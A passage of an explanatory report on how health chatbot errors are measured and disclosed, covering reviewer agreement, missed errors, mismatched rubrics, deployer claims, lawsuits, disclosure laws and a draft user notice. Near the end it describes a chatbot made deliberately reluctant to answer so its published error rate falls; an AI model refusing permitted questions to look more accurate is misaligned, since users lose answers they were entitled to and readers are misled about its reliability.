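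Measures like alpha can also be low just because one verdict is rare. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) give a veterinary example in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two examiners judged whether dogs' eyes were healthy enough for breeding and agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, or 88%. But Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two raters, was only 0.18 because nearly all the eyes passed. When the researchers altered the data so that about half the eyes passed, with the examiners still agreeing on 53, kappa rose to 0.77. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* notes that this problem affects all kappa-like measures.

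But rarity doesn't explain the 0.15, because other reviewers have agreed far better on errors that were about as rare. In Miao, Gu and colleagues (2026), *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis*, five gynaecologists judged 305 answers about this common vaginal condition from ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Doubao. They classed 31 answers (10.2%) as unsafe or potentially unsafe, almost the same share as the "error" verdicts in California. Yet their kappa for safety was 0.88, so any two of them agreed on about 98% of the answers.

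The gynaecologists had more guidance. For each question, they had a list of the points, warnings and referral advice that a good answer should contain, and they first practised on 25 other answers. They also judged whole answers for safety instead of searching each passage for any kind of error. Together, these factors probably explain much of the difference.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, also gave their reviewers reference points for each question. Two specialists in sexually transmitted infections scored 180 answers from GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 on six qualities, without being told which model had written them. Agreement between the two, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.79 for accuracy to 0.95. They gave identical accuracy scores to 95% of the answers.

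High agreement shows that reviewers applied a standard consistently, but they can all miss the same thing. If the list for a question leaves out a drug interaction, five gynaecologists may all pass an answer that doesn't mention it. Specialists may also misjudge what patients can follow. The two infection specialists rated GPT-5.4's answers easier to understand than DeepSeek's, although a standard readability formula estimated that readers would need about 16 years of schooling for GPT-5.4's text and about 12 for DeepSeek's.

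### What people and GPT-5 each caught

Cecil and Freedman used the rulings to build two lists of errors, one from the doctors and one from the fact-checkers. They then calculated what share of each list a reviewer or model had caught.

| Who searched for errors | Caught, by doctors' rulings | Caught, by fact-checkers' rulings |
|---|---|---|
| One first reviewer | 21% | 20% |
| GPT-5, original run | 71% | 80% |
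| GPT-5, new runs | 67% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59% | 65% |

GPT-5's original run had an advantage because its own flags helped determine which sections received a ruling. The new runs and Gemini had less of this advantage but still caught about three times as many errors as a typical person.

One answer listed both Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as causes of greasy stools. GPT-5's comment was that ulcerative colitis doesn't usually cause them. The doctor who ruled on the section had at first seen nothing wrong, but called the listing of ulcerative colitis a major error after reading the comment.

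GPT-5 also passed 173 of the disputed sections in which the doctors found errors. Most of these had gone to the doctors for a ruling because at least one person had flagged them. A deployer that replaced its human reviewers with GPT-5 would catch more errors overall but miss some that people notice.

Among the first reviewers, the medical professionals caught the smallest share of errors. Judged by the doctors' rulings, they caught 12%, compared with 22% for the students and 37% for the AI researchers. The comparison is rough because the groups read different sections. The students and AI researchers had to look up at least one source for each answer, while the medical professionals could rely on memory, which may help explain the gap.

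Reviewers miss even more errors when they rate whole answers. The first reviewers also rated each answer's overall accuracy from 1 to 3. Among answers with three or more sections and a perfect average rating, most had an error in at least one section. Many chatbot studies, including the one from Melbourne's sexual health clinic, rate only the whole answer.

An incomplete list of errors can also make a good automated checker look useless. If Cecil and Freedman had kept only the sections on which all the first reviewers agreed, they would have had 1,339 sections with six errors. GPT-5 found five of the six, but only 2% of its alarms would have counted as correct, compared with 90% after the rulings. Huang and colleagues relied on errors that clinicians had marked, so they may also have underestimated the share of GPT-5.4's alarms that were correct, which they put at barely half.

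Cecil and Freedman found signs of the same problem in MedExpert, an existing dataset of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. GPT-5 flagged 65 sections that the original reviewers had passed, and doctors confirmed an error in 51 of them (78%). One section described bleeding after amniocentesis (a test of the fluid around the fetus) as normal, but it is a reason to call a clinician. Another wrongly described the patient's feet as being in stirrups. The doctors used a broader definition of error than MedExpert's, so not all 51 were oversights by the original reviewers. The doctors also rejected 27 of the 59 errors that the original reviewers had marked and GPT-5 had not.

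### What the disputed sections cannot show

The researchers chose the 834 sections because someone had flagged an error or the prompt had asked for one, so the 83% does not mean that 83% of chatbot statements are wrong. Even the full set of answers would give an inflated error rate, since a quarter came from prompts that requested an error.

Nobody ruled on the roughly 1,300 other sections that made claims. Any errors there that both the first reviewers and GPT-5 missed are absent from the lists, so each probably caught a smaller share of the errors than the table shows.

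However, some of the first reviewers' "misses" were errors they hadn't been asked to look for. The researchers told these reviewers that they didn't need to check references, but told the doctors that a nonexistent publication could count as a minor error. The doctors may also have been too easily persuaded by comments from GPT-5 or a first reviewer, since in 20% of their rulings they identified an error only after reading those comments.

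The second group's rulings are also uncertain. Where two doctors ruled on the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but alpha was only 0.05 because nearly all their verdicts were "error". Doctors agreed with fact-checkers on 73% of the rulings. They disagreed, for example, about a chatbot's claim that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, an infection spread by ticks, can leave teenagers with long-term fatigue. The fact-checker found no source for this and called it a fabrication, while the doctor considered it correct. Because the sample wasn't random, the study also can't show how often such reviewers would agree on ordinary chatbot answers.

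### From an observed rate to a true one

Missed errors make a published rate too low. If reviewers catch a share *s* of the faulty answers and never flag a sound one, then:

observed rate = s × true rate, so true rate = observed rate ÷ s

If reviewers report errors in 1% of answers but catch only half of all errors, the true rate is 1% ÷ 0.5, or 2%. This is a simplified version of the correction used for the AI Overviews, and it assumes reviewers never mark a correct answer as wrong.

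Doctors may catch fewer than half of the errors in AI-written replies. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care physicians AI-written drafts of replies to patients, some of which contained errors. The physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

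| Share of errors caught | Basis | True rate if reviewers report 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One half | Illustration | 2% |
| One third | Physicians checking draft replies | 3% |
| One fifth | First reviewers in California | 5% |

Flo's 0.90% rate of inaccurate dialogues would rise to 1.8% if its clinicians caught half of the inaccurate ones, and to 4.5% if they caught a fifth. They probably caught more than a fifth, because the chatbot covered a narrow subject and they could compare its answers with written rules. The California figure is also for single sections, whereas a reviewer needs to notice only one error to classify a whole answer as inaccurate.

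The formula fails if false alarms are about as common as the errors. Suppose reviewers catch half of the faulty answers but also flag one sound answer in 200. If they flag 1% of answers, about half of those flags are false alarms, and the true error rate is also 1%. The first reviewers in California did raise some false alarms. The doctors rejected 13% of the errors these reviewers had marked, and the fact-checkers rejected 25%.

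A second reader helps. If two people work independently and each catches half of the errors, together they would catch three quarters, but if each catches a fifth, together they would catch only 36%. A deployer can estimate *s* for its own reviewers by mixing answers with known errors into the ones they read. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, though, as Flo found with its checking model, Critic.

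### American criteria for Indian answers

Besides making mistakes, reviewers can correctly apply a standard that doesn't suit the user. *Beyond the Rubric* (Dey et al., 2025) reports this problem with Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot for women in an underserved community in Mumbai. The Myna Mahila Foundation, a women's health charity, offers the chatbot, which uses retrieval and can refer questions to human experts.

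The researchers found 637 questions about sexual and reproductive health in HealthBench, the test with physician-written criteria that the Northwestern team used on Google's AI Overviews. They gave Myna Bolo the 330 single-message questions, and it answered 244 (74%). HealthBench's automated grader gave the answers consistently low scores, although local health workers had rated several of them highly. Two Hindi-speaking co-authors then compared the answers with the criteria. They describe seven mismatches, including the five below.

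| Question | Myna Bolo's answer | HealthBench's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Is breastfeeding in public legal? | No law in India forbids it | Mention that US law protects it |
| What does a coil cost? | Free in government hospitals, about 150–300 rupees from a pharmacy | Mention insurance cover, or up to $1,300 without it |
| Which fish are safe in pregnancy? | Rohu, katla, pomfret and other low-mercury fish | List high-mercury fish to avoid, such as shark and swordfish |
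| "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" | Advice about heavy bleeding for 48 hours | Explain that heavy bleeding may be normal at age 48 |
| Depressed and sleepless two weeks after giving birth | Turmeric milk, meditation and herbal tea, and a doctor if the feelings persist | Name antidepressants such as sertraline |

A low score is the rubric's fault if the missing information would not have helped this user where she lives. American insurance rules and breastfeeding laws would not help a woman in Mumbai, so the first two answers should not have lost points for omitting them. The "48" could mean hours or age, and the best reply might have covered both.

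The other two answers have real gaps. Advice on which fish to avoid would be useful in India too, even if the list named different species. The researchers reasonably argue that a chatbot shouldn't suggest prescription drugs to a new mother. But Myna Bolo told a woman who was crying every day that her feelings were normal, and recommended a doctor only if they didn't go away. An Indian physician might also have marked that answer down, for a different reason.

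A rubric for the wrong country can also make a chatbot look better than it is. If Myna Bolo had told a user in Mumbai that her insurance would probably pay for a coil, it could have gained points for a misleading answer. The study of sexually transmitted infections has a similar limitation. One question was whether teenagers can get tested without their parents knowing, and the specialists judged the answers against US law.

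Dey and colleagues give no average score and don't report how many of the 244 answers had this problem, so we can't tell from their examples how much of the low score was undeserved. Some of them work for the foundation that built the chatbot. The researchers tested it only in English, although it also works in Hindi, Marathi and a mixture of Hindi and English. They didn't test how reliably an automated grader would judge answers in those languages.

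### Fourteen thousand questions in Nepali

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries*, Sharma, Khadka and colleagues (2026) used local experts and criteria designed for Nepal. Between October 2023 and February 2024, they recruited 9,035 people across the country, about a fifth of them community health volunteers, to put their own questions to GPT-3.5. One version answered from its training alone, and the other retrieved passages from 22 booklets, leaflets and training manuals. Four specialists in sexual and reproductive health graded the replies to 14,132 questions.

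The specialists judged 62.1% of the replies accurate and 13.8% inaccurate, and most of the rest were presumably partly accurate. Only 35.1% were "proper", meaning accurate, complete, relevant, safe and in the language of the question, among other requirements. Accuracy was similar with and without retrieval. Some replies were in the wrong language, since 84.2% of the questions were in Nepali but only 73.5% of the replies were, and 7.5% of the replies mixed languages.

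The paper also states that 74.0% of all replies were incomplete, but this can't be right if 35.1% were proper, since a proper reply has to be complete. The 74.0% is probably a share of the usability problems found, not of the replies, because the shares for the five kinds of problem (incomplete, irrelevant, too long, outdated and culturally unsuitable) add up to exactly 100%.

Many of the incomplete replies may have been caused by the test rather than by gaps in the model's knowledge. The researchers limited the length of GPT-3.5's replies, and 65% of them stopped mid-sentence. A grader is right to mark such a reply as incomplete, but the score is weak evidence of what the model would have written with more room.

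Two specialists agreed well when they graded the same replies for accuracy. Kappa was 0.76 on 100 replies with three possible grades and 0.87 on 500 replies with two. The researchers did not measure agreement on completeness, safety or cultural fit, and only one specialist graded each conversation in the main analysis.

The grading standard may also have shifted during the study. The researchers later gave GPT-4 100 randomly chosen questions from the original set and found that 50% of its replies were accurate, compared with 26% of GPT-3.5's. But GPT-3.5 had scored 62.1% on the full set, and chance can't plausibly explain so large a gap. Either the sample was unusual or the specialists graded it more strictly. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is more reliable than either score if the specialists graded both models the same way. GPT-4 still did poorly on Nepali in Roman letters, which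 accounted for 17 of its 21 inaccurate replies.

How graders define "unsafe" can affect the results even more than how strictly they grade. The specialists in Nepal classed 98 replies, or about 0.7%, as unsafe, while the gynaecologists in the bacterial vaginosis study classed 10.2% as unsafe or potentially unsafe. This surely doesn't mean that GPT-3.5 was safer in Nepali than five chatbots from 2026 were in English. In Nepal, "unsafe" meant a poor response to life-threatening violence, abuse or a mental health problem. The gynaecologists counted any statement that could plausibly contribute to harm, such as recommending boric acid without warning that it is dangerous to swallow.

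## What deployers tell users and what they should tell them

Few people who use a health chatbot will read a study of it. They learn about its errors mostly from the organisation that offers it, through a line under the text box, a product page or an advertisement. Some of these statements are general warnings and others claim the chatbot is safe, but very few give a measured error rate.

### Warnings, promises and rates

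Bot MD, which sells chatbots to hospitals and clinics, promises "No Hallucinations, Ever" in *Peace Of Mind for Healthcare* and "100% reliability and accuracy" elsewhere on its site. The company says its software only picks responses from material the hospital has approved, and declines or suggests a human when its confidence is low. If so, the promise of no hallucinations may be true in the same narrow sense as Ask-A-Question's "zero hallucinations". But 100% reliability and accuracy don't follow, because an approved answer can still be the wrong one for the question, as Rosa's mismatches showed. Bot MD gives no mismatch rate. It gives a figure of 90% for the share of patient inquiries the chatbot is meant to handle, not the share it answers correctly.

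The World Health Organization took the opposite approach with S.A.R.A.H., a "digital health promoter" with an animated face that it launched in April 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that it spoke eight languages and covered topics such as mental health, tobacco and healthy eating. The WHO warned in a disclaimer that the answers "may not always be accurate" and were not medical advice, and said it took no responsibility for the content of conversations (Healthcare IT News, *The WHO's unhealthy approach to artificial intelligence*).

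The warning was honest, but it applied equally to every answer, so it gave users little help in deciding which ones to doubt. When reporters asked whether US regulators had approved the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, S.A.R.A.H. replied that it was still in trials. The regulators had approved it in 2023, according to Quartz. Some of the chatbot's training data was years old, so a warning about recent drugs and statistics would have been more useful.

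OpenAI also relies on general warnings. When it announced ChatGPT's health features in January 2026, it said they were designed to support medical care, not replace it, and were "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". At the US launch in July, it added that ChatGPT can still make mistakes and that users should verify important information, CFOtech US reported. It also told the public that every GPT-5.6 model had outperformed GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of difficult health tasks.

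That figure compares models and doesn't give an error rate. OpenAI's reported 71% fall in flagged factual problems has the same limitation, because the share of faulty answers could have fallen from 20% to 5.8%, or from 1% to 0.29%. The difference matters because OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) puts the number of people who ask health questions at more than 300 million a week. If each asked one question and one answer in 1,000 was wrong, there would be more than 300,000 wrong answers a week.

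Sexual-health services have published little more. Audere Africa, the developer of Aimee, described its safeguards as effective but gave no hallucination rate. Among them, only Flo Health has published a rate, in a research paper that few of its app's users are likely to read.

| Organisation | Statement | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Bot MD | "No Hallucinations, Ever" | Claim of safety |
| Audere Africa | Safeguards effectively limited inaccuracies | Claim of safety |
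| WHO | Answers "may not always be accurate" | General warning |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT can make mistakes, so verify important information | General warning |
| Flo Health | Inaccurate answers in 0.90% of 5,195 live dialogues | Measured rate |

### What US states allege about ChatGPT

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate suits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly allege that the company made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. They also allege that it falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". The suits focus on children, violence and suicide, but they also allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice.

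Nebraska's suit alleges that OpenAI misled the public into believing that ChatGPT is a safe tool that puts safety first, as KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026) reports. Iowa's petition, described in Opsahl's *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026), also accuses the company of failing to give proper warnings. It cites parents who say their teenage son died after taking a combination of drugs that ChatGPT had told him was safe. Florida, which had already sued in June, argues that OpenAI's advertisements present ChatGPT as useful for managing healthcare without disclosing that it makes mistakes or hallucinates, according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026).

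These are allegations, and individual cases can't show how often ChatGPT gives bad medical advice. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT and that "no system can be perfect", as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) explains that the states are using general consumer-protection laws. The suits matter to smaller deployers because these laws cover what a business tells its customers about almost any product. OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT can be wrong. If the states succeed anyway, a disclaimer in one place may not protect a deployer that advertises safety in another.

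### When a company advertises an error rate

Texas has already used its consumer-protection law to challenge a company's published error rate. Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff, advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same figure. The state's attorney general alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. The company denied this and settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty (Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*).

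A rate that low is very hard to establish. By the 3/n rule for a test with no errors, the company would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations, using reviewers who would have noticed any that occurred.

Under the settlement, Pieces must disclose how it defines any measure of accuracy it advertises, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Alternatively, it can have an outside auditor substantiate its accuracy claim, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The company must also tell customers about known limitations and risks. The terms last five years, HIPAA Journal reports.

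These conditions are sensible, but they bind only one company, and those on metrics apply only when it advertises a figure. A competitor that publishes no rates has nothing to define or audit, so the easiest response to the settlement is to stop publishing them.

### What disclosure laws require

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires the supplier of a chatbot to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The information must reach them by their first interaction at the latest. This duty has applied since August 2026 and does not require any mention of errors.

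California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to write messages about a patient's health. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. In an online chat, the notice must stay visible throughout. The law exempts messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed, and it doesn't cover administrative matters such as appointments.

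Suppose the sexual-health clinic in the earlier examples is in California, and its chatbot tells a patient that ulipristal works for only 72 hours. If the notice and the clinic's phone number are on the screen, the clinic has met its duties under AB 3030. The phone number may help her more than the notice, since a nurse could correct the mistake. It is less clear whether the law covers a general question from an anonymous visitor, who may not be a patient. The law may not apply at all to an app company that isn't a medical provider.

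Neither law requires anyone to publish an error rate for such a chatbot. The EU's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. Those duties do not yet apply, and the instructions are for the organisation that uses the system, not its patients. A chatbot that only gives general health information may not count as high-risk.

### What research guidelines ask for

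Researchers have more detailed standards for publishing results than deployers have for informing users. The CHART Collaborative, an international group of researchers and clinicians, published its *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* in 2025. Under its checklist of 12 items, divided into 39 smaller ones, authors should identify the model and version, give their prompts, state when and how they asked the questions, and explain how they chose the number of questions. They should also define good performance and describe who judged it.

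*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of medical uses, with 19 main items and 50 subitems. It also covers how developers trained or adapted a model and the people who labelled the data or judged the output.

Several problems described earlier would have been easier to resolve if the papers had followed these lists closely. For example, the Melbourne comparison did not state plainly that its confidence intervals were calculated by counting each answer three times, and Flo's paper is unclear about whether it counted answers or conversations. But both guidelines cover only reporting, so a study can satisfy every item even if its chatbot is wrong half the time. The guidelines also don't cover what happens if a deployer changes the model after publication, after which the published rate no longer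 describes what users receive.

### Whether warnings change what people do

A notice that AI wrote an answer affects how people see it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave 2,280 people identical medical advice and varied only its stated source. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed AI was involved, and they were less willing to follow it. Because the advice was the same in every group, the label did not help them tell good advice from bad.

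A general disclaimer can have the same weakness. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer questions alone, see a language model's advice and then answer again. The tasks were logical reasoning and estimating quantities in pictures. They tested three ways of discouraging blind trust, including a disclaimer. People followed wrong advice less often, but they generally did not get better at judging when to follow the advice. With a health chatbot, some users would therefore reject a correct time limit for emergency contraception along with the wrong ones.

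Warnings attached to particular answers look more promising. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and let most of them see answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, as in the title, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The benefit depends on the chatbot hedging mainly when it is wrong, because hedging at random would be no better than a general disclaimer.

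Whether citations help or mislead people can depend on whether they read them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with no citations, one or five. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had picked them at random, but trust fell among people who checked them. But in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that people relied less on incorrect answers that came with sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

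A deployer that adds links should measure how many users open them. If almost nobody does, the links may raise trust without exposing errors. This could matter a lot, since the Northwestern audit of Google's AI Overviews found that the cited pages failed to support an estimated 43% of the statements it could check.

The evidence on giving users numerical error rates comes from a different kind of system, a model that predicts the outcomes of speed dates. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked people to make these predictions with the model's help, and gave some of them a figure for its accuracy, between 60% and 95%. People trusted the model more when the stated accuracy was higher, but the effect shrank once they had seen how often the model was right.

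Users of a health chatbot seldom learn whether its answers were right. Someone who reads a wrong explanation for her loss of interest in sex may never find out that it was wrong. A stated error rate could therefore influence her for much longer than it influenced the people in the experiment, which is a good reason to publish one only if it is sound. None of these experiments tested a published error rate on people using a real health chatbot, so its effect on them is unknown.

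### A notice for users

The evidence supports a short notice that describes the chatbot's specific weaknesses and tells users when to check an answer. The draft below uses results from Flo's live release. The draft's reporting button and emergency advice are suggestions, not features of Flo's app.

> You are talking to an AI program, not a person. It answers questions about the topics in this programme, and some of its answers are wrong. Our clinicians read about 5,200 real conversations. About 9 in every 1,000 contained an answer that was wrong, incomplete, confusing or off the point. In 13 conversations, they found something that could cause harm, usually minor. They may have missed other errors. The chatbot sometimes makes complicated things sound too simple. It can't diagnose you or judge how urgently you need care. Check with a doctor or pharmacist before you start, stop or change a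 medicine or contraceptive. If you have severe pain or heavy bleeding, or you are in danger, call the emergency services. If an answer looks wrong, tap "Report this answer".

The notice gives the rate as "9 in every 1,000" rather than "99.1% accurate" because the second, though also correct, could suggest that users needn't read further. The notice mentions harmful cases separately because an accurate answer could still be harmful. It leaves out the confidence interval because a user would probably act the same whether the rate was 6 or 12 in 1,000.

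Flo would first need to confirm whether the 47 errors were a share of individual answers. If so, the notice would have to say "about 20 in every 1,000".

A deployer should also test the notice. It could show the notice to half of its new users, then compare how often the two groups open a source, report an answer or call a clinic. To find out whether the notice improves judgement, it could give volunteers prepared answers, some of them wrong, and count how many right and wrong answers they accept.

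### A technical note for everyone else

Clinicians, journalists, regulators and other deployers need more detail than users do. The notice should link to a longer note that lets them recalculate the rate and judge how far it applies to another group of people. The table applies this to Flo.

| Item | Entry for Flo's live release |
|---|---|
| What counted as an error | An answer that clinicians judged wrong, incoherent, incomplete or irrelevant. No separate count of invented facts |
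| Unit and denominator | 47 of 5,195 dialogues. The paper also refers to 5,000 responses, so Flo should confirm the unit |
| Rate and interval | 0.90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65% to 1.16%. The interval covers chance only |
| Severity | Potential harm: 11 minor, 2 significant, none considerable or major. A true rate of major harm of up to 0.06% is compatible with these results |
| Answer coverage | Unpublished. Flo should give the share of questions declined, and the share declined by mistake |
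| Graders | Clinicians, in a study that Flo ran. The share of errors they miss is unknown |
| Questions | Real ones, from about 3% of the programme's eligible users, mainly on desire, arousal, relationships and contraception |
| Languages | Flo to list each language, with its own error rate |
| Version and dates | Flo to give the model, the version of its rules and the dates of the review |
| Known weak points | Small factual mistakes, oversimplified explanations and unclear wording. In the stress test, also complicated relationships and borderline situations |
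| Reporting errors | Flo to give a contact, a target time for replies and the number of reports that led to corrections |

The rows on severity and coverage do the most to prevent misreading. Readers need the severity row to know whether 47 errors were clumsy sentences or dangerous ones, and the coverage row to know whether the error rate is low because the chatbot declined every difficult question.

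Deployers are most likely to leave the row on graders vague. The California study found that reviewers can miss most errors, yet "reviewed by clinicians" sounds like a guarantee. The note should therefore give the share of deliberately planted errors that Flo's clinicians caught.

Separate rates for each language can reveal failures that the average hides. In one small test in Nepal, for example, nearly all of GPT-4's inaccurate replies were to questions in Nepali written in Roman letters. A deployer with too few users in a language to calculate a useful rate should give the raw count, such as "1 error in 40 answers", instead of a percentage.

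### The case against publishing a number

Some deployers might reasonably prefer to publish no rate at all, because a single number is easy to manipulate. Flo's own results could support three different claims:

- Inaccurate: 47 ÷ 5,195 = 0.90%
- Potentially harmful to any degree: 13 ÷ 5,195 = 0.25%
- Potentially significant harm or worse: 2 ÷ 5,195 = 0.04%

Flo's paper gives all three counts, but a marketing department could report only the last one, as "99.96% safe", without changing any of them. Deployers should publish the definition and the full breakdown with the rate, much as the Texas settlement requires. They should also choose the definition before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever one gives the lowest rate.

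Differences in definition also make it risky to compare deployers. A reader who compares Flo's 0.90% with the 21% for Azure, the restricted chatbot in Melbourne, might conclude that Flo's chatbot is more than 20 times as reliable, although the two studies used different questions and different definitions of an error. If deployers withheld their rates, people would still compare products, but they would rely on advertising. A better solution would be a shared set of questions, held by an outside body, with every chatbot's answers graded in the same way. Until that exists, a deployer's rate is most useful for comparison with the same deployer's earlier rates.

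Refusing more questions can also lower a chatbot's published error rate, so a deployer under pressure to lower that rate could deliberately make its chatbot as reluctant to answer as the site-only GPT-4 chatbot in Japan. Publishing answer coverage beside the error rate only partly reveals this, because coverage also falls when users ask more questions outside the chatbot's subject. Reviewers therefore need to read a sample of refusals and count those that were mistakes.

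False reassurance is harder to prevent, because even an accurate average can badly understate the risk for some users. Flo has not published error rates by topic, but as an invented example, suppose 90% of its dialogues were about desire and relationships, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10% were about contraception, with a rate of 4.5%. The overall rate would still be 0.90% (0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 4.5%), but someone asking about contraception would face five times the published risk. With about 520 dialogues and 23 errors, the confidence interval for contraception would run from roughly 2.6% to 6.2%, which is wide but would still justify a special warning on the topic.

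Regular users may also mistake the per-dialogue error rate for their total risk. If 0.90% of dialogues contain an error and the errors are independent, someone who has 50 dialogues has a 36% chance of getting at least one inaccurate answer (1 − 0.991⁵⁰). Most of these errors would be harmless, by the clinicians' grading. Deployers will protect users better by telling them which decisions to check than by giving them the rate alone.

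The most serious objection to publishing error rates is that it can put the deployers that look hardest for errors at a disadvantage. Suppose one chatbot makes errors in 2% of its answers and its reviewers catch half of them, while another makes errors in 4% and its reviewers catch a fifth. The first deployer will publish a rate of 1% and the second a rate of 0.8%. The less accurate chatbot will appear more reliable, and the first deployer will have a reason to review less carefully.

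Deployers would correct much of this distortion by publishing the share of planted errors that their reviewers caught, but they could plant errors that are easy to catch. An outside auditor could instead choose the errors and independently grade a random sample of answers. A small charity that can't afford an auditor could publish its raw counts and some of the errors its reviewers found, so that readers can judge how closely it checked the answers.
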